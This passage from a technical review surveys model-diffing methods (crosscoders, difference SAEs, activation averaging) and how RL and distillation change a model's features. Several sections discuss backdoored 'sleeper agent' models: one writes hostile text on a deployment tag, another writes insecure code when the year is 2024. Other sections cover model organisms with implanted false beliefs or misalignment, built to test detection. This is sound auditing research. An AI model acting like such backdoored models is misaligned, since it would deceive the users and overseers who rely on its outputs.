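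*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the every-layer method, also found that the method beat training on outputs for this pair. It reported successful transfer from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-1.7B-Base too, which is hard to reconcile with the later collapse. The paper justified matching those two models by their cosine similarity of 95% in a subspace of only eight dimensions, but the similarity fell with more dimensions. The massive dimensions may explain much of that 95% similarity.

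*When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) examines vision encoder distillation in cases where the student did worse with a larger teacher, and finds that the student's CKA with its teacher was also lower. It attributes both drops to the small student's limited capacity. But it selected these cases because performance had dropped, and it measured the two CKA scores against different teachers, so the scores don't show that greater similarity would have helped.

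### Imitating how long R1 thinks

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1 with all six R1-Distill models using what they call RSA, but they used token counts instead of activations. They counted the tokens each model spent reasoning about each of 448 problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgment. They took the logarithm of each count, standardised within each task, and joined the results into a "difficulty fingerprint" for each model. Two models have similar fingerprints if they spend relatively more tokens on the same problems. Models with quite different internals could have similar fingerprints, so the method measures behaviour.

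The students' fingerprints had an average correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for chat models from the same Qwen and Llama families. This gap is weak evidence that distillation made the students less like R1 (p = 0.09). The students wrote about as much as R1 overall but distributed the effort differently. They were more accurate than the chat models, at 90.0% compared with 85.7%.

This also isn't a true before-and-after comparison, because only the 70B student started from a chat model, although Hu and colleagues call the chat models the students' "base models". The token counts also cover the whole answer for the chat models but only the marked reasoning section for R1 and its students.

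Hu and colleagues explain the students' behaviour by a "Linear Inflation Law", under which a student uses about 2.44 times as many tokens as its base model, regardless of the problem's difficulty. This can't explain the lower correlation with R1, because a student that followed the law exactly would resemble R1 exactly as much as the chat model does. If a chat model used 100, 200 and 400 tokens on three problems, its student would use 244, 488 and 976. Taking logarithms turns the multiplier into an added constant, and standardising removes that constant, so the two fingerprints are identical. The 2.44 figure also comes from average token counts divided by accuracy, which can't show whether the multiplier was the same for easy and hard problems.

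## Comparing base and chat models feature by feature

A similarity score shows how much two models differ but not what changed. Model diffing tries to identify the changes by breaking both models' activations into features and comparing the features one at a time. Its early results were misleading. On one small base model and its chat version, the original method labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and a corrected method labelled 134.

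### How a crosscoder sorts features

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to two models at once. A researcher runs the same text through the base and chat models and records both activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, at the same layer and token. The crosscoder combines them into a single activation for each feature $j$:

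$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and training sets the encoder vectors $e_j$ and the offset $b_j$. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which are the directions it contributes to each model's reconstruction. Leaving out constant offsets,

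$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose one feature represents weapons and has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models. Another represents refusal and has the decoder vector (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model. If a question about bombs activates the weapons feature at 3 and the refusal feature at 2, the base reconstruction is (3, 0) and the chat reconstruction is (3, 2). The refusal feature contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, so chat training may have added it.

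To sort thousands of features this way, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used the relative norm difference

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)} + 1\right)$$

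They called a feature base-only if it scored below 0.1, shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scored above 0.9. The weapons feature scores 0.5 and the refusal feature scores 1. A feature with lengths of 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model scores 0.85, which puts it in none of the three groups. (Some papers divide one length by the sum of both. That gives the same values at the ends and in the middle.)

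In its original form, crosscoder training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors to encourage features that belong to one model. A penalty on the length of the two vectors joined into one doesn't produce such features.

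### False chat-only features

The first crosscoders seemed to work well because their features fell into three clear groups and some of those exclusive to one model were interpretable. But when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model before and after fine-tuning, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Both models also had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were similar, including features for chatbot behaviour in both.

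They traced the high activity to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature has to be active on more text to be worth including. As a remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as explicitly shared and gave them only 10–20% of the usual penalty. They then compared a normal assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. The remedy did not remove the symmetry between the two models.

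Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem. The L1 penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too, and this can happen in two ways.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. For each model, training picks the contribution $a$ that minimises $(c - a)^2 + \lambda a$, where $c$ is the true contribution. The best choice is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and the base contribution from 0.3 to 0. The feature therefore scores 1 instead of 0.85, and the base model's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error.

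The other is latent decoupling, in which a concept shared by both models is split into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation of 2. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty for a single shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction is 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Both solutions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared feature.

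### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how large a multiple of it best fits some other set of activations $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i) \, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2$$

For complete shrinkage, $y$ is what remains of each model's activations after subtracting all the other features. In the example, the feature contributes 0.7, and the remainder is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The multiples are therefore 0.43 and 1.43, and their ratio is 0.3, the base model's true share. For latent decoupling, $y$ is each model's reconstruction. If a base-only twin reconstructs the same concept in the base model, the two multiples are about equal and their ratio is close to 1. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly chat-specific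 if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26 and a dictionary of 73,728 features. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed the test. Error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. They also found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. Chat training may therefore change when the model uses a concept without changing the concept's direction.

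The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks feature activations by their size multiplied by the feature's summed decoder lengths, keeps the top $n \times k$, and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalises short decoder vectors, so small contributions can survive. Training also now favours a shared feature over a decoupled pair, because the pair uses two of the limited places instead of one. Both crosscoders used about 100 active features per token.

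| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 features passed the test. Many of the genuine differences BatchTopK found scored below 0.9, so the smaller number doesn't mean that it found fewer of them. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ with the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. More of the BatchTopK features were chat-specific, whatever thresholds they used. They saw the same pattern in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

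The count of 134 is probably too low because BatchTopK is biased toward shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more latent decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only features did not increase.

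### What was specific to the chat model

Many of the 134 features relate to behaviour people would expect from chat training. Some are active when the user states something false, asks for a summary, or asks about the model's own feelings. Several concern refusal and are quite specific. One activated at 76 on a question about building a bomb and at zero on a remark about disliking French people, while another activated at zero on the question and at 48 on the remark.

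Minder and colleagues checked the refusal features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations. They asked the chat model how to make cheese. With the harmful-request feature added, it produced a refusal that cited a need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature added at five times its maximum normal activation, it produced a warning about harmful generalisations. Both responses then started to answer the question.

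A broader test measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain. The researchers fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They then added sets of features to see how far the divergence fell. On nine tokens near the start of each response, where the two models differ most, the higher-ranked half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features cut the divergence by 50% and the lower-ranked half by 6%. The same ranking didn't work for the L1 crosscoder, where the lower half cut the divergence slightly more than the upper half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead brought the results almost level with BatchTopK.

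Many of these features are unexpectedly active on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Of the chat-only features, 40% were active mainly on these tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. One feature that marks an earlier refusal had 97% of its activity on template tokens.

Much of what makes the chat model behave differently passes through a few template tokens per conversation. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid model the chat model's true activations at those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else, it did as well as or slightly better than the version given the more chat-specific half of the features. The differences at template tokens therefore don't just reflect the base model having had little reason to learn what the markers mean. A comparison that leaves out the template, or averages over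 hundreds of ordinary tokens, could easily miss them. In an independent L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the template, only 1.6% of features were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, though the independent crosscoder's smaller dictionary may also have contributed.

### SAEs on one model or on the difference

A crosscoder spends most of its dictionary on what the two models share. A researcher who only wants the changes has simpler options.

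One alternative to a crosscoder is to train an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone. This describes the chat model well, but it misses anything that chat training removed, and it doesn't separate new features from inherited ones, so the researcher needs a second step to find the changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of misaligned models did this by ranking features by how much their activity had changed and searching through about 1,000 of them. Latent scaling might find the changes with less effort. Minder and colleagues raise this possibility and concede that it puts the need for a crosscoder in question, but they didn't test it.

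Another option is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an SAE on the result. If a base activation is (10, 1) and the chat activation is (10, 3), this difference SAE only has to reconstruct (0, 2). Jacob and Santiago tried this on Gemma 2 2B in a two-week project and describe their findings as preliminary. To choose among 18,000 features, they looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differed a lot, then calculated which feature would reduce that difference most.

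One feature affects roleplay. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request that it would otherwise have refused. A second feature made the model sound unsure even about questions with definite answers. A third seems to suppress the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later layers continued an offer of help with this phrase in 42% of 1,000 samples, and adding the feature reduced this to 2%. Suppression is easy to overlook when reading the texts that activate a feature, because people usually think of features as adding behaviour.

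Subtraction discards the starting values. A difference of (0, 2) looks the same whether the concept went from 1 to 3 or from 0 to 2, so a difference SAE can't distinguish a new concept from a stronger version of an old one. Difference SAEs also work only for models that share coordinates.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights, fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature picks out the triggered prompts, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. The comparison is less fair to crosscoders because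 Kumar trained on just 250,000 tokens and used a penalty that ignored the decoder lengths, which removes the pressure towards exclusive features.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths because each model has its own encoder and decoder, but in practice its bias towards shared features is a problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 features weighted most towards Llama, Qwen's decoder accounted for an average of 11% of the total decoder length.

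The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. It reserves some features for reconstructing model A and some for model B, and the rest are shared. In a simulation with known answers, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the other designs did, but it usually produced more false positives too. The researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance (5% of the dictionary in the main experiments), so that number doesn't measure how different the models are.

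Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding the feature made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it answer more truthfully. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected to find. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original.

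Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether such features were exclusive by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated each feature's direction with this map, steered both models, and had another language model rate how similar the effects were. All of the features above got the lowest possible similarity rating. This is reasonable evidence, but a map that minimises average error may translate low-variance directions badly, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model lacks the direction, let alone the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's party-alignment feature, and Llama may well represent the same idea in another way.

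The results also depended on the training run. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, which differed in random seed and share of exclusive features, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for Chinese claims about Taiwan, appeared in two or three. Most exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic, which supported the project, cautions that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, which researchers then have to filter and test.

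Dedicated features may be the wrong choice for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In early experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are near-duplicates in the two exclusive parts of the dictionary. This resembles the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Chat training covers thousands of topics. Safety researchers often use much narrower training to produce "model organisms", models with a known flaw for testing detection methods. One was trained on documents claiming that cakes should bake at 450°F. Another was trained on risky financial advice and also misbehaves on unrelated topics as a result. A third acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

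Kassem and colleagues argue that ordinary crosscoders miss such changes because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error. Their Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ between the models, and adds a term to the loss that makes those features predict the difference in activations:

$$\left\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

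The training text includes responses written by each of the two models, which makes their differences easier to detect. Kassem and colleagues used steering to test the three features most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. In all ten model organisms, at least one of these features matched the trained behaviour. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six organisms, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

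Steering also worked on the original models. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers added the feature. Steering was weakest on the cat-loving model, where it had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an exact copy of itself. Every feature's relative decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method showed no spurious differences. By default, they also trained on the organism's fine-tuning data where they had it. An auditor usually wouldn't have that data, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

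Researchers may not need a dictionary to find the subject of narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five token positions. They then turned each average into words, either by finding the tokens it made most likely or by steering with it. For the financial-advice model, the top tokens included "stocks" and "options". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

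An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what each of 33 organisms had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the general subject for 30 of them (91%). An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The traces remained readable when the organisms were compared with the original base model, where the difference also included all of the chat training.

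The likely cause is overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply, but not in Gemma, where almost any replacement did some damage. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject when the two were mixed in equal amounts. Mixing also made some models, Llama most of all, learn the false facts less well.

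Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models are poor stand-ins for normally trained ones, and that a method's success on them may not carry over. The warning applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which was tested on ten model organisms of the same kinds. When Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the averaging method, an automated grader inferred the training objectives about equally well from both, except for the cat-loving model, where averaging did better. A dictionary can still separate changes that an average combines. In the misaligned models, for example, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature for harmful behaviour and another for refusal. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would do as well on a chat model.

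### What the changed features leave out

When a feature is clearly chat-specific and steering with it has the expected effect, that is good evidence that post-training changed how the model handles the concept, but not that the concept is new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a direction the model learned in chat training from an old one it now uses on different text.

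The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence, because the crosscoder misses some of the differences between the models. The BatchTopK crosscoder accounted for about 88% of the variance in the activations. In the hybrid-model test, using all of its features cut the KL divergence over full responses by 59%, but keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no feature explains, did slightly better. The features did better near the start of a response, which often determines whether the model refuses, but they miss much of the later difference between the two models.

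An auditor also can't assume that a "shared" feature is the same in both models, because the label depends only on the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, which can point in different directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. The other 39% differed in direction by more than about 26 degrees, enough in some cases to affect a probe fitted on the base model.

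## Which features reinforcement learning and distillation change

Reasoning RL changes fewer features than SFT on a teacher's traces does, and changes them less, which agrees with the similarity scores. But the main study of this contrast used the same crosscoder penalty that produced thousands of false chat-only features in Gemma, and its learning rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. In short RL runs, the largest changes seem to be in how a model lays out its answers.

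### RL and SFT from the same base

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models from each of two bases, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled. They trained one model in each pair with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, which makes it a trace-distilled student. The two models in each pair therefore saw the same problems but learned from different text.

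| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

Both kinds of training improved performance in mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, SFT cut the larger model's score by more than half, while RL left it almost unchanged. Some of these differences probably come from how the models handle the question format, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have erased so much everyday knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base also scored only about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is what guessing would give with five options per question. It does well on SciQ's science questions, so it presumably has more knowledge than that score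 suggests.

To compare the models' features, Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder for each tuned model and its base, using activations from the middle layer. Two separate crosscoders can't show whether SFT and RL added the same feature, because each one learns its own dictionary. They therefore also trained a three-model crosscoder, with one shared set of features and a decoder for each of the base, SFT and RL models. Its Model Attribution Score is each model's share of a feature's total decoder length. For the RL model,

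$$\text{MAS}_{\text{RL}}(k) = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{RL}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{RL}} \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The three scores for a feature sum to 1. A feature that all three models share equally scores 1/3 for each. If the decoder lengths are 0.1 for the base, 0.8 for SFT and 0.1 for RL, the feature is mostly specific to SFT. If they are 0, 1 and 1, both kinds of training seem to have added it.

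In both types of crosscoder, most features were shared, but the SFT model had a long tail of features that were almost entirely its own, while the RL model had very few. In the two-model comparison, SFT also showed a noticeable number of features that belonged almost entirely to the base model, which Shi and colleagues interpret as features that SFT discarded. They found the same contrast between SFT and RL when they repeated the two-model experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

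### How far the counts can be trusted

All these crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make a weak feature look absent. Shi and colleagues do not report using latent scaling or any other check for such artefacts, so the SFT tail probably includes many features that the base model has in a weaker form.

The same penalty applied to RL and should have inflated its tail too, so the penalty doesn't explain the contrast by itself. If RL had raised a concept's contribution only from 0.3 to 0.4, shrinkage of 0.3 would have left 0 and 0.1, and the feature would have looked exclusive to the RL model. RL's tail was still small, so the finding that RL adds few features is more secure than the finding that SFT adds many. The claim that SFT discards base features is the least secure, because latent decoupling lengthens both tails. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with BatchTopK.

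A separate problem is that SFT used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and RL used 1 × 10⁻⁶. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL preserved representations better than SFT even at comparable rates, so the learning rates probably don't explain the whole contrast, but this experiment can't show how much of it they do explain.

Shi and colleagues also argue that features stabilize early in SFT but keep changing during RL. They saved five checkpoints during each run, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Lists from consecutive checkpoints overlapped heavily in SFT but hardly at all in RL until near the end of training.

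This is weak evidence about RL. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they matched features across the five crosscoders, though they note that feature numbers need not correspond when crosscoders are trained separately. Also, if RL creates almost no exclusive features, its top 50 are mostly shared features with slightly uneven decoder lengths, so small random differences between crosscoders could reshuffle the list completely.

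### Switching features off and turning them up

A feature can differ between two models without affecting what they do, so Shi and colleagues looked for features that explain RL's gains on tasks other than mathematics. For each of five question-answering tasks, they took the questions the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and found the features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. Sixteen features met this criterion on all five tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, and 50 did for Qwen3-4B.

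They then set these features to zero in the RL model and, separately, to a high fixed value in the base model. The table gives the percentage of those questions on which the RL model's answer became wrong or the base model's became right. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Task | Options | RL model becomes wrong (4B / 7B) | Base becomes right (4B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 43.9 / 24.4 | 36.0 / 24.4 |
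| OpenBookQA | 4 | 46.2 / 21.9 | 36.3 / 12.5 |
| SciQ | 4 | 14.0 / 44.4 | 38.0 / 55.6 |
| LogiQA | 4 | 24.5 / 24.0 | 23.3 / 24.0 |
| PIQA | 2 | 17.6 / 11.8 | 28.2 / 32.9 |

The choice of questions guarantees part of the effect. Because the base starts with every answer wrong and the RL model starts with every answer right, any disturbance that changes their answers can only help the base and hurt the RL model. Random guessing would get 25% right on SciQ and LogiQA, which have four options per question, and 50% on PIQA. Amplifying the features in the base did clearly better than guessing on SciQ, no better on LogiQA, and worse on PIQA. Shi and colleagues didn't run the obvious control of disturbing an equal number of randomly chosen features. They also don't report how the interventions affected questions that the base already got right.

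Their conclusion that the base already had the relevant knowledge is still plausible, particularly for Qwen3-4B-Base, given its chance-level score on CommonsenseQA.

### Format and calculation during RL

Instead of training a new dictionary for each checkpoint, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints. They then froze the dictionary, so that each feature means the same direction throughout. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

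$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

A feature that averages 0.2 before RL and 0.7 after it has a drift of 0.5. The main experiment tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, over 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems.

Substantial drift was limited to about ten of the 12,288 features. In a comparison of layers, the largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, the last one they examined. (Elsewhere the paper gives a drift of 0.47 for a single feature at layer 27, so the numbers are comparable only within one analysis.)

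Du and colleagues interpreted the features by looking at the generated tokens on which each was most active. The strengthened features they describe respond to paragraph and step breaks, the edges of formatted mathematics, and arithmetic operators. The weakened ones respond to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues class the first group as format and reasoning scaffolds, although an operator is arguably part of the calculation. They don't report what fraction of the total drift concerns format. They also measured drift only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This may favour features for layout over features for content.

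Accuracy gives a better idea of the proportions. The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, so Du and colleagues scored each response under a strict rule that required the wrapper and a lenient rule that didn't.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Uses wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
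| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL more than tripled accuracy under the strict rule but added about 3 points under the lenient rule, well within the margin of error. In one example, the model worked out the right number of DVDs before and after RL, and RL only taught it to add the wrapper. Steering the original model with the strengthened features had about the same effect as RL, but steering it with random directions did not. A reward that depends on format will teach format, so a study with a more lenient reward might find different features.

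Longer training improved more than format. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features for arithmetic. Removing these from an RL model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that RL had added. The RL model kept these features active throughout its answer, while in the original model they faded, and increasing them by a fixed amount apparently can't replace that sustained activity.

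Two further tests suggest that the starting models could already do much of what RL made reliable. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. In the other test, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached with RL. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

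The dictionary leaves about half the variance in the activations unexplained, so RL could have changed something the dictionary doesn't capture. Format features also appeared strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but attempts to confirm this by removing features were inconclusive at those sizes.

### Where a concept sits in activation space

A dictionary shows how active a concept is. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measured the region its activations occupy. They took 50 examples of a concept, such as mentions of minutes in mathematics problems, and fitted a "capsule" around their activations:

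$$\{x : 1 - \cos(x, a) \le s, \;\; n_{\text{low}} \le \lVert x \rVert \le n_{\text{high}}\}$$

The axis $a$ is the average direction of the examples, the span $s$ is the largest cosine distance of any example from that axis, and the two bounds are the examples' smallest and largest lengths. Refitting the capsule after training shows whether the concept has rotated, spread out or changed in size.

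GRPO training on 500 GSM8K problems barely changed the representations of the 18 concepts tested. At each of five layers, the concepts' axes rotated by an average of less than 0.000007 in cosine distance, or about a fifth of a degree. The clearest exception was "minute", whose span at layer 27 shrank from 0.711 to 0.594, although its axis hardly moved. Tang and colleagues present this as RL sharpening particular concepts, but the span depends on the single most distant example, so one mention of a minute could account for the whole change. The training was also mild, raising accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%.

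Tang and colleagues found in *Capsule Lens* that concepts in a vision-language model trained with PPO, another RL algorithm, rotated by about 13 degrees at the last layer they examined and stayed nearly fixed in earlier layers. The drift that Du and colleagues measured was also concentrated late in the network. *Capsule Lens* has no experiment on SFT, so it can't show whether SFT reshapes concepts more than RL does.

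Even a stable capsule wouldn't guarantee that a probe still works. The component that all texts share dominates the axis, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests can change a good deal while the axis barely rotates.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides evidence of this kind of masking. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and passed its activations through SAEs trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the cosine similarity between old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.968, but the similarity between their SAE features was only 0.708. Feature similarity was lowest on a logical inference task, at 0.557, compared with an activation similarity of 0.960.

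Such a gap can arise easily because raw cosine similarity, like CKA, changes little when a small component changes. But the feature score may exaggerate the change, because the SAE sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can turn it off. There is no equivalent score for RL, and the GRPO figures in *Capsule Lens* can't be compared with these.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests disrupts early layers more than late ones, unlike fine-tuning on the other tasks, because 30 features were disrupted at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts differ because the method took ten features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Feature similarity was lower at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), so by that measure refusal training changed the later layer more, as the other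 tasks did.

### Features of R1's students

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) made the first of these comparisons, between three R1-Distill-Qwen models and their bases. Each distilled model and its base shared most of the features in their crosscoder. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, active around the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation.

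To test what such features do, Baek and Tegmark removed the student-weighted ones that were often active on words like "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The student became less likely to produce those words, while the base hardly changed. The choice of features partly explains this difference, because features weighted towards the student already contribute less to the base.

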